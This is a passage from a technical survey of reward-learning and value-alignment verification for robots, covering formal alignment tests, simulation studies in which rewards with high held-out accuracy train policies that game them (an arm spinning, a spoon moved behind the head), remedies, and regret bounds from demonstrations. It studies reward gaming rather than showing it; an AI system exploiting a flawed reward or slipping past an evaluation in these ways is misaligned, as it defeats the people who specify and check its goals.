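where V\*(s) is the best return that any policy can get from state s and V^π′(s) is the return that π′ gets from there, both under the person's reward. The difference is regret, measured separately from each state. This is stricter than a limit on average regret. The kitchen arm might always reach a cup in its usual place and knock over a cup that someone has moved. If people rarely move the cup, the arm's average regret is close to zero. From the state with the moved cup, however, it loses the full value of a reach, which is 1, so it is not even 0.9-value aligned.

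The tester then looks for the smallest set of questions T that satisfies two limits:

P(π′ passes T) ≤ δ_fpr for every π′ that is not ε-value aligned

P(π′ fails T) ≤ δ_fnr for every π′ that is ε-value aligned

The first limits false positives, which let a bad robot through. The second limits false negatives. Without it, a tester could satisfy the first by failing every robot. Exact verification sets both ε and δ_fpr to zero, so only a robot with an optimal policy can pass.

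### Turning the person's policy into conditions on the weights

Checking whether the person's optimal policy is also optimal under the robot's reward is too weak a test. Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards that pass it the consistent reward set, and this set always includes the all-zero reward. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so a robot that maximised it could spin on the spot.

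Reversing the requirement fixes the problem. Every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward R′ must also be optimal under the person's reward R, written OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R). The rewards with this property form the aligned reward set, which excludes the zero reward unless the person is indifferent to everything.

With linear rewards, the tester can write this requirement as a list of inequalities. Let μ(s,a) be the feature counts to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the person's optimal policy. If a is the person's best action in s and b is any other action, the person's weights w satisfy w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0. The tester requires the same of the robot's weights w′:

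w′·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0 for every state s and every other action b

Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two with a plane through the origin and keeps one side, called a half-space. Weights that satisfy all of them make the person's policy strictly better than any policy that departs from it by a single action. By a standard result in dynamic programming, the person's policy is then the only optimal one, so a robot that maximises w′ must follow it. Replacing > with ≥ would give the consistent reward set and let the zero weights back in. (This argument assumes one best action per state. If several tie, the tester can impose the conditions for every way of breaking the ties.)

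Suppose the better of two actions makes one more unit of progress than the worse one and has two fewer units of arm speed, a difference of (1, −2). With weights (1, 0.4), the better action scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 higher, and the robot passes. With weights (1, 0.6), the better action scores 0.2 lower (1 − 1.2 = −0.2), and the robot fails because the reward for speed outweighs the lost progress.

Passing one condition certifies very little, since other choices add their own. Suppose the full list for the arm has four.

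| Better action minus worse (progress, speed) | Condition on the robot's weights | Does the test need it? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | w₁ > 0 | Yes |
| (1, −2) | w₁ > 2w₂ | No, the conditions for (1, 0) and (1, −4) imply it |
| (1, −4) | w₁ > 4w₂ | Yes |
| (2, −8) | 2w₁ > 8w₂ | No, it repeats (1, −4) |

The difference (1, −2) is the average of (1, 0) and (1, −4), so any weights that satisfy those two conditions satisfy it as well. The robot with weights (1, 0.4) fails the shortened test, because 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. A robot with weights (1, 0.2) passes.

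For longer lists, the tester solves a linear program for each condition in turn to check whether any weights violate it while satisfying all the others. If none do, the condition can be removed. A task with 1,000 states and four actions starts with 3,000 conditions. With two features, at most two conditions remain, because the weights that satisfy them all form a wedge in the plane, which has only two edges. With three or more features, there is no such fixed limit.

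### Which questions are enough

Brown and colleagues prove that any of four kinds of question allows exact verification if the robot acts optimally under its own reward and shares the person's features.

| What the tester can query | How the answers settle the conditions |
|---|---|
| The reward weights | The tester inserts them into the inequalities |
| The rewards of chosen states | With d features, d states with linearly independent features determine the weights |
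| The values of states and actions | Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of an action leaves the reward |
| Preferences between trajectories | A pair whose feature counts differ by (1, −4) checks the condition w₁ > 4w₂ |

For example, if the robot's reward is 1.4 in a state with features (1, 1) and 0.4 in a state with features (0, 1), its weights must be (1, 0.4). Preferences reveal less, since each answer gives only the direction of one inequality, but that is enough for the test. The arm would need only two comparisons.

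Knowing only which action the robot would take is not enough to certify its reward. The choice doesn't show whether the robot rated another action equally highly, so a robot with the zero reward can get every answer right by luck. The tester also can't turn a correct action into a condition on w′, because the inequalities assume that the robot follows the person's policy afterwards, but the robot chose its action expecting to follow its own policy, which may be different.

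Without a link between states, the tester has to check them all. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) notes that this is often impossible in tasks with as many states as autonomous driving. Random sampling finds only common errors. If a policy is wrong in 1% of states, a tester needs 299 random states for a 95% chance of finding an error, and a policy that is wrong in one state out of a million will almost certainly pass the same test.

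### Two environments in place of infinitely many

The conditions so far come from a single environment, so a reward that meets them may still teach the arm the wrong behavior in another kitchen. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments are enough to verify alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states.

The idea builds on *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which lets a learner choose the environments in which it observes an agent. Amin and Singh rescale each reward so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. Two non-constant rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment if and only if they match after this rescaling.

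Suppose that, on this scale, the person gives 0 to a cup on the floor, 1 to a cup in the hand and 0.6 to a cup on the table. In the first environment, the robot can leave the cup on the table for good or enter a lottery that puts it in the hand for good with probability 0.59 and on the floor for good with probability 0.41. An aligned robot leaves the cup on the table. In the second environment, the chance of winning is 0.61, so an aligned robot enters the lottery. A robot that makes both choices, and isn't indifferent in either, must give a cup on the table a score between 0.59 and 0.61.

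An environment specifies what happens in each state separately, so the same two environments can test every state at once, with a slightly different lottery for states near the ends of the scale. If the robot passes, its rescaled reward is within 0.01 of the person's everywhere. The bound on regret for rewards with a small error in every state then limits its regret at γ = 0.9 to 0.2, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10, for any actions and transition probabilities. Amin and Singh need a larger, logarithmically growing number of environments because their learner has to search for each unknown reward, whereas the tester already knows which value to expect.

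The small number of queries understates the work, because each query returns a whole policy, with an action for every state. The tester must also be free to choose the transition probabilities, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real kitchen. Amin and Singh point out that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out a constant reward, so the tester needs another way to check whether the robot is indifferent.

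A tester who knows how often the robot takes each action can also infer its reward from environments that were not designed for the purpose. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that choose actions by the Boltzmann formula. With 10 states and four actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. The missing 10 correspond to the values of the states. Observing an agent with the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment determines the reward up to a constant.

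Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a check on the rank of a matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors, and extend the check to linear rewards. They warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the rank. They also prove that no number of environments identifies the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. This limit matters less for verification than for learning. As long as the robot can't affect the weather, a reward for good weather adds the same amount to every policy's return, so missing it does no harm.

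### Gridworlds and simulated driving

Brown and colleagues tried their tests in a wide range of gridworlds and in a driving simulator. In a gridworld, the experimenter can calculate every optimal policy and so check whether each verdict is correct. When only a robot's actions could be observed, the researchers used heuristics in place of the exact test. One heuristic checks the robot's actions in critical states, where the best action is worth much more than a typical one. Such a test can be very short, but it can pass a robot that makes mistakes only in states the test leaves out.

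In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) repeated the gridworld experiments. They rewrote the software from scratch but consulted the original code and corresponded with the original researchers. They also made the reward a non-linear function of the features in some experiments and gave the robot more actions in others. They report high accuracy, with low rates of false positives and false negatives, using a minimum number of questions. The experiments were small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so the results show that the method works in worlds of that size but provide little evidence about larger ones.

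The driving simulator has continuous actions, so a tester can't list every alternative to the best one. It also covers the more realistic case of a person who can't state a reward but recognises good driving. The tester has to build the test from this person's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Each comparison gives one inequality, and the tester drops the redundant ones and checks whether the robot's reward ranks the remaining pairs the same way.

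The test can pass misaligned robots if the person has compared too few pairs. In the kitchen arm example, if the person has compared only the pair with difference (1, −2), the test misses the stricter condition from (1, −4). If the robot's weights are (a, 1 − a), with every a between 0 and 1 equally likely, robots with a below 0.8 are misaligned, but those with a between 0.67 and 0.8 still pass, which is a false positive rate of one in six. The test can also fail a robot with exactly the right reward if the person makes mistakes. A person who answers each of ten questions correctly 98% of the time has an 18% chance of giving at least one wrong answer, which is enough to fail that robot if the test allows no mistakes. Brown and colleagues' approximate tests are therefore more useful here than exact ones.

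### Robots that do not meet the assumptions

The exact certificate applies to a robot that maximises its reward perfectly, which trained policies rarely do, so a reward in the aligned set can still be hackable. The arm that earned 1 for reaching the cup and 0 for anything else would pass, because reaching the cup is the only optimal behaviour under its reward, but training on that reward can make the arm worse partway through.

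The tests also make the strong assumption that the person and the robot use the same features. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) explains that people judge what they see by their own features, while the robot interprets their answers as if they had used the robot's. The paper calls it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person. If the arm has no feature for spilling, no question about the weights will distinguish a careful reach from one that spills.

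A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing a feature. If no reward it can represent explains a person's corrections, its estimate of β, the person's reliability, is low. But *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) warns that noisy human input can have the same effect. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a way to distinguish a missing feature from a badly learned one, and evaluates it on a simulated seven-joint arm that learns from physical pushes. Such a check would have to come before the alignment test, because the test assumes the features are correct.

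Neural rewards lack the linear structure. They have no short list of weights to read, a few sampled rewards don't determine the rest, and the conditions on the network's parameters no longer form half-spaces. A tester could treat the last layer as a linear reward over learned features, but would then need to know how the person weights features they have never seen.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a reason not to expect a short test for arbitrary policies. The paper constructs a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for every setting of its variables, which makes verifying safety coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to prove the policy unsafe, but with 30 variables there are about a billion settings to search. The paper extends the result only to error tolerances below the policy's smallest possible nonzero error rate,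 so it doesn't rule out efficient tests with larger tolerances. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. A rational robot with a linear reward is one of the easy cases.

In that easy case, a few weights determine all of the robot's behaviour, so a few answers can cover states nobody tested. Without that structure, a finite test is evidence only about the situations it includes, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for language models.

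### Checking a neural reward through explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, extend verification to neural rewards by checking the reasons for a score as well as the score itself. In their example, a self-driving car has learned from recordings in which dogs always appear with people. A reward for stopping only when both are present fits these data perfectly. The tester picks a recorded scene with a person and a dog, and the software shows how much each feature contributed to the reward. If the dog contributed little, the car may not stop for a dog alone, a situation that none of the recordings show.

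If the tester rejects an explanation, the method draws another reward from the posterior, and the tester indicates which of the two explanations is closer to the intended reasoning. The method then updates the posterior and repeats the test. With a linear reward, the gradient with respect to the features is the weight vector, so one correct explanation from the tester reveals all the weights. Saliency maps, a common kind of explanation, show only the absolute size of each contribution, so with five features they leave up to 32 possible combinations of signs.

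Mahmud and colleagues tried this in five small simulated tasks whose test environments contained situations missing from the training data. The table gives the true reward of policies trained on each learned reward, averaged over 60 random seeds. The explanations are gradients, and the feedback ranks pairs of them.

| Task | Form of reward | Without explanations | With ranked explanations | Best possible |
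|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | Linear | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | Linear | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | Linear | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe route | Neural | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | Neural | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

The neural rewards needed 256 rankings, compared with 64 for the linear ones, and still fell short of the best possible result. In the coin task, the worst run scored only 17.7. Results also depended heavily on the type of explanation. With saliency maps, the average in the dog task dropped to −15.6, far below the result without explanations, because the maps did not show whether stopping for dogs was good or bad.

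These figures measure how much the feedback improved the rewards, not how often the test passed a bad one. The logic also has a gap for neural networks, because a gradient describes the reward near one state and a network can have quite different gradients elsewhere. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, leaves formal guarantees to future work.

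Mahmud and colleagues criticise the 2021 test for detecting a misaligned reward without correcting it, and for checking only situations that occur in training. The first criticism is fair. The second is fair only for a test built from one environment, because the two-environment theorem covers new dynamics as long as the states stay the same. Neither method can certify a neural reward in states it has never encountered.

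Other work uses similar questions for less ambitious purposes. *No Free Checker* (2026) surveys ways to evaluate robot policies, including RoboArena, which ranks fixed policies by people's preferences in double-blind comparisons. These comparisons require no access to a reward or its features, but the top-ranked policy may still be bad. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an absolute standard, in which the robot calculates a high-confidence bound on its own regret and stops asking for demonstrations when the bound is low enough.

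## Simulations in which accurate learned rewards train bad policies

Engineers usually check a learned reward by holding back some of the person's comparisons, fitting the reward to the rest, and counting how often it ranks the held-back pairs correctly, which is simpler than an alignment test. Tien and colleagues, who trained the simulated arm that folded up and spun, studied whether rewards that pass this check train good policies. They used simulators with a known true reward so they could measure how badly each policy did and look for the cause.

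### High accuracy, low success

They concentrated on three tasks. In the first, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the second, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the third it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a reward function, which served as the true reward. For reaching, it is

R = −‖tip − target‖ − ‖action‖²,

so the arm loses reward for being far from the target and for using its motors hard.

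Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get executions of varying quality, they made the expert act at random with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at each step. The largest data set had 324 executions, which form 52,326 pairs. In each pair, the execution with the higher true reward was labeled as better. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these labels and tested its accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other executions. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The results are averages over three random seeds.

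| | Reaching | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned return, policy trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

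The last two rows show that the bad policy has the higher learned return in all three tasks, so training getting stuck can't be the main reason for the low success rates. Even an algorithm that searched perfectly would not choose the good policy. For reaching, it would find a policy with a learned return of at least 45.0, and the good policy's is only 3.4.

The same comparison can also show that the learned reward is not at fault. Tien and colleagues ran it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 52,326 comparisons. The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the expert, but its return under the learned reward was also lower, at 191 compared with 816. The learned reward therefore ranked the two policies correctly, and the problem was in the policy's training. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which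 was one of the network's inputs. With only 780 comparisons, the learned reward was wrong on this task too.

Adding more comparisons helped some tasks more than others. In the feeding task, the success rate rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326. In the reaching task, reward accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the itch-scratching task, the success rate never exceeded 1.3%.

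Held-out accuracy is therefore not a reliable detector of reward gaming. The held-out pairs come from the same noisy experts as the training pairs, so they test the reward only on behaviour that such experts produce. This failure is consistent with the theorem that a low average error does not ensure low regret. The success rates are weak evidence of how often the check fails in practice, because Tien and colleagues picked tasks that exhibit the problem and used a formula to supply every label.

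### Behind the head and round in circles

The feeding policy fails because the learned reward tracks signed distance from the mouth instead of absolute distance. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in metres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like x itself. Almost all the recorded executions approached from the front, where the two are equal, so both give −0.2 at 20 centimetres from the mouth. At the same distance behind the head, the true term is still −0.2 but the learned one is +0.2. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and sometimes behind it.

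The spinning arm has a different cause. The training data included folded arms, which the learned reward correctly scored below successful reaches, but no arms spinning at high speed. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the data, so the network gave it a slight positive weight. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the reward and recorded speeds stay below 5. Speed then adds at most 0.05 per step, too little to change many rankings. At a speed of 100, it adds 1 per step, which can outweigh the rest of the reward.

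Tien and colleagues found these errors with saliency maps that show the sign and size of the learned reward's gradient with respect to each input at each moment. They also plotted how much each input varied during an execution. For the spinning arm, the joint speeds had a small positive gradient but varied over a very large range. For feeding, the gradient on the signed distance stayed positive past the mouth, where a correct reward's gradient would turn negative. Interpreting these maps requires knowing what sign each gradient should have, which is feasible for the 13 named inputs of the reaching task but much harder for the pixels of a camera image.

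Itch scratching was the hardest of the three tasks to fix. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the itch, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact and does not press too hard. The learned reward instead gave extra weight to the motion of two joints, and the policy turned the last section of the arm in a circle near the itch. More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem. Adding an input for whether the robot had just completed a scratch greatly improved performance, but a designer needs a working scratch detector to provide that input.

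### Irrelevant inputs, label noise and missing information

To measure distribution shift, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those the policy later visited. They used the classifier's outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is higher when they are easier to tell apart. The estimate doesn't use the true reward, so engineers could also calculate it for a real robot.

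| Change to the experiment | Task | KL divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant inputs | Itch scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Remove irrelevant inputs | Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Add noise to the labels | Feeding | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Add noise to the labels | Reaching, 52,326 pairs | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Hide the food from the reward network | Feeding | 4.7 | 45.7 |

Distractors are inputs that the true reward ignores, such as joint angles and speeds in the reaching task. Removing all of them from that task improved the policy drastically, and performance got worse almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the distance from spoon to mouth, which the true reward does use. Deleting inputs that look irrelevant is therefore a useful precaution, but it can't correct a learned reward that uses a relevant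 input wrongly.

Larger reward networks did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task with the largest data set. On the reaching task with the same amount of data, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. One comparison used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions. The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states the policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

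The noise experiments simulated four kinds of imperfect judge: one who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, one who gives less weight to early events, one who skips pairs in which both executions are bad, and one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Noise made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. The Boltzmann judge mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. The reward learned from its labels was at least as accurate on the test as one learned from perfect labels, but it trained a far worse policy. In these experiments, a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy could train a worse policy than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

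Hiding information had the largest effect. When the reward network could see the spoon but not the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a robot trained on a reward with full information, which did much better than the feeding reward in the main experiment. A policy with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the failure came from the reward network, which could not learn the task without seeing the food.

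The KL estimate gave a clear signal in this case, but it is not dependable. It fell slightly when noise was added to the large reaching data set, and what counts as a high value differs from task to task. Tien and colleagues also tried subtracting it from the learned reward during training, with weights from 0.01 to 10, but no weight helped. The policy appeared to game the penalty as well, since the classifier that calculated it was another fixed neural network. A penalty that directly compares the policy's action probabilities with those of a reference policy avoids this particular weakness.

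They also tried collecting new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 executions from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. Test error remained very low, but the policy remained poor. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether more rounds or better-chosen pairs would have worked. Still, it is evidence against assuming that new feedback will automatically fix a reward.

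### Training a second policy from scratch

When the reward and the policy train together, the final policy can be good even if the final reward is bad. The policy may have learned from earlier versions of the reward, so the final version only has to maintain that behavior. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward and using it to train a new policy from random initial settings. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had run a similar test on video games, but only briefly and without studying what makes the failure more likely.

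McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah and 2,000 simulated comparisons in every run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training made the original policies better and the new ones worse.

Their explanation is that a well-trained policy mostly produces good running, so the person compares good runs with each other. The reward is then trained on little data from the stages between lying still and running, which a new policy has to pass through. At one million steps, the comparisons covered the range from bad to good more evenly. Tien and colleagues' results on the same robot are consistent with this. Their executions ranged from expert to fully random, and with enough of them the learned reward ranked the expert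 correctly. This is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in other ways, including the number of comparisons. McKinney and colleagues also found no such effect in a small gridworld.

McKinney and colleagues could see the wrong rewards directly in a second gridworld, which had two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, and the original policies spent most of their time there. The outer room was nearly absent from the comparisons, and a single network sometimes gave high rewards to cells in it. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many got close to zero. When the rewards of five networks were averaged, every new policy did at least as well as the original. If the networks' errors in an unvisited cell are independent, averaging five of them cuts the typical error by more than half, so a wrongly high reward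 is less likely to exceed the real one. All five networks can still learn the same error if the data support it, such as using signed distance instead of absolute distance.

Retraining requires the true reward only for exact scoring, so engineers working with a real robot could train a second policy on the learned reward and have people judge whether it behaves like the first. A clear difference would show that the learned reward doesn't specify the behaviour by itself. This matters if they want to use the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different robot, but much less if they plan to keep only the original policy. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, because both policies may game the reward in the same way. The test also doubles the amount of training.

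Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later trained new policies on their repaired rewards. These policies came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, pandemic response and insulin dosing. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further but made the insulin policy worse, so they recommend retraining for the same number of steps as the repair used.

### Calm water and the right kind of question

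The simplest remedy is to find comparisons that separate the true cause from whatever happens to accompany it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests ways of doing this on six gridworld tasks. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A policy trained on a reward for calm water can therefore earn it by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has a usual position or colour in 90% of the training worlds and varies freely in the test worlds. Low-return executions make up at most 10% of the recordings, to reflect the fact that real data sets rarely contain many damaging failures.

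IMPEC keeps a list of executions ranked from best to worst. It uses a reward network with a probability distribution over its weights to choose the execution whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. A person then compares this execution with a few others on the list until its place is clear. With 30 executions on the list, binary search takes about five comparisons, and the new position implies a preference between the new execution and every other one not tied with it.

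| Task | Average true return, standard method | Average true return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a moved goal | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

Both methods had the same number of questions, but each average comes from only five runs, and only one difference has a p-value below 0.05. Each run learns either the goal or the accidental cue, which the averages do not show. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.08). Chen and colleagues describe the evidence as not particularly strong.

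With 900 labelled pairs, six times as many as IMPEC started with, the standard method still failed in some runs, but with 1,500 it became about as consistent as IMPEC. More data had helped much less with the reaching arm, probably because the gridworld recordings included some agents that stopped in the wrong place, so a larger sample contained more counterexamples. With IMPEC, one wrong answer can misplace an execution and generate a set of wrong preferences. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and did not test this.

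### Reasons, masks and targeted questions

The studies from 2022 and 2023 used small networks and low-dimensional inputs, but the problem persists with camera images. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for simulated robots that have to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. With images as input, the standard method had a held-out accuracy of 83.3% for picking up the cube and 100% for pulling it. After the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 16.7% and 5.3%. The pulling reward ranked nearly every pair backwards because it had learned the colour.

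A held-out test can detect this kind of error if it contains the right pairs, such as large cubes in the other colour or spoons behind the head. But the tester has to suspect the particular confusion in advance, and could then add those pairs to the training data instead.

The proposed remedy asks people for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits the representation of each execution into a part parallel to this vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training then makes the first part explain the preference and keeps the second part about equal for both executions. With four tasks trained together, accuracy after the colour swap was 96.0% for picking and 98.0% for pulling.

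Part of this improvement came from varying the tasks. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four without reasons already raised accuracy to 53.3% and 58.7%. In a version without images, providing reasons for only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78.3% accuracy on picking after the swap, compared with 54.0% for the standard method. All the experiments were simulated, and the reasons were synthetic and always correct. The researchers acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

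Spurious cues affect rewards learned from demonstrations too. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a language model use an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" to mark which of 19 state variables mattered. During training, they added random noise to the other variables one at a time and penalised the reward network if its output changed. This works better than deleting the unmarked variables, because the language model makes mistakes and, with a penalty, the network can still learn from the demonstrations that an unmarked variable matters. In simulation, the method needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction only as an extra input.

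They also tested it with 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a physical Franka arm. Regret was 44.8% lower than with the earlier method, and 59.4% lower with perfect marks. This was a limited test of gaming because the researchers used each reward only to pick the best of a fixed set of recorded trajectories. No policy could search for a new trajectory that the reward overrated, like the spinning arm.

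Other recent methods have the robot look for gaps in its own data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup uses variance to predict which features its demonstrations leave unclear, then requests new demonstrations about those features. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same kind of detection to preference queries. It assumes that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, so its queries, like those of the alignment tests, can't reveal a feature missing from the list. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let people move objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only the moved object can explain the change.

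Large visual reward models show a similar pattern on real recordings. *Position* (2026) reports that they give too much weight to signs of progress that only correlate with success. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained policies on a physical arm and compared each reward's offline scores with the resulting policy's success rate. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation was 0.40 for ranking executions and 0.24 for recognising successes. With so few combinations, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

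## Performance bounds from demonstrations, tested in simulation and with people

Held-out comparisons test the reward, which can pass even if the policy trained on it does badly. Calculating an upper bound on the policy's regret is a more direct check. Brown and Niekum imagine a hospital robot that learns to lift patients by watching demonstrations. The hospital would first want to know how much worse the robot's lift might be than the best possible one. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

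The policy being tested, called the evaluation policy, can be produced by any method, including training on a reward that it may be gaming. Because the true reward is unknown, early guarantees allowed for the worst possible reward. Brown and Niekum consider only rewards that could plausibly explain the demonstrations. This makes the bound on performance loss far lower, but the bound then depends on a model of the demonstrator.

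### Bounds from feature counts

With a linear reward, the gap between two policies' returns is w·(μ₁ − μ₂), the weights times the difference in feature counts. Abbeel and Ng used this to calculate how many demonstrations are enough for a policy that matches the observed counts to come within ε of the demonstrator's return, with probability at least 1 − δ. Syed and Schapire (2008) later proved a second version. With k features, the required numbers are:

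Abbeel and Ng: m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire: m ≥ 18 / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The second is smaller only if there are more than nine features. Both use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m measurements can be from its expected value, whatever their distribution. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total over one demonstration lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The error of the average shrinks with the square root of m, so halving ε takes four times as many demonstrations.

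Brown and Niekum derive a simpler limit to use as a baseline. If the demonstrator is optimal, the evaluation policy's regret is exactly w·(μ_demo − μ(π)). They look for the weights that make this as large as possible while their absolute values sum to one. Moving weight from a feature with a small gap to the feature with the largest gap always increases the total, so the worst reward puts everything on one feature:

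regret ≤ max over features i of |μᵢ(demo) − μᵢ(π)|

The worst-case feature-count bound is never larger than the straight-line distance between the two sets of counts, which Abbeel and Ng used.

The bound can still be very loose. Suppose the person's demonstration with the kitchen arm has counts of 1.26 for progress and 1.9 for speed, and a slower policy has 1.20 and 1.0. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.9, so the bound is 0.9. The regret is that high only if the person wants speed for its own sake and doesn't care about the cup. If the person wants only progress, the regret is 0.06. The bound doesn't take into account the other actions the person could have taken, which would show whether they wanted speed for its own sake. It also requires complete demonstrations, and enough of them to estimate the counts. With only a few, the regret can exceed the calculated number.

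### Sampling rewards that explain the demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning accounts for the rejected actions through the Boltzmann model of the demonstrator. But with eight continuous weights, a computer can't calculate the posterior probability of every candidate reward. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this problem by drawing samples from the posterior distribution.

The algorithm starts from any set of weights. It solves the task for those weights, which gives the Q-values and therefore the probability of the demonstrations. It then proposes a small random change to the weights and repeats the calculation. The algorithm moves to the new weights if their posterior probability is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one. For example, it accepts weights a third as probable one time in three. In the long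 run, the time it spends near each reward is proportional to that reward's posterior probability.

Brown and Niekum started from a uniform prior and kept the absolute values of the weights summing to one at every step. In their gridworlds, they ran the chain for 10,000 steps. They discarded the first 100, which still depend on the starting point, and then kept every 20th because neighbouring steps are nearly identical, which left about 495 rewards. They also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, since a few common pairs could otherwise dominate the result.

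The demonstrations can be incomplete, or even a set of unconnected state-action pairs. They can also be imperfect, because the method compares the evaluation policy with the best policy for each sampled reward rather than with the person's own performance.

### From sampled losses to a bound

For each sampled reward Rᵢ, the next step is to calculate the regret that the evaluation policy would have if Rᵢ were the true reward:

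Zᵢ = (best return under Rᵢ) − (return of the evaluation policy under Rᵢ)

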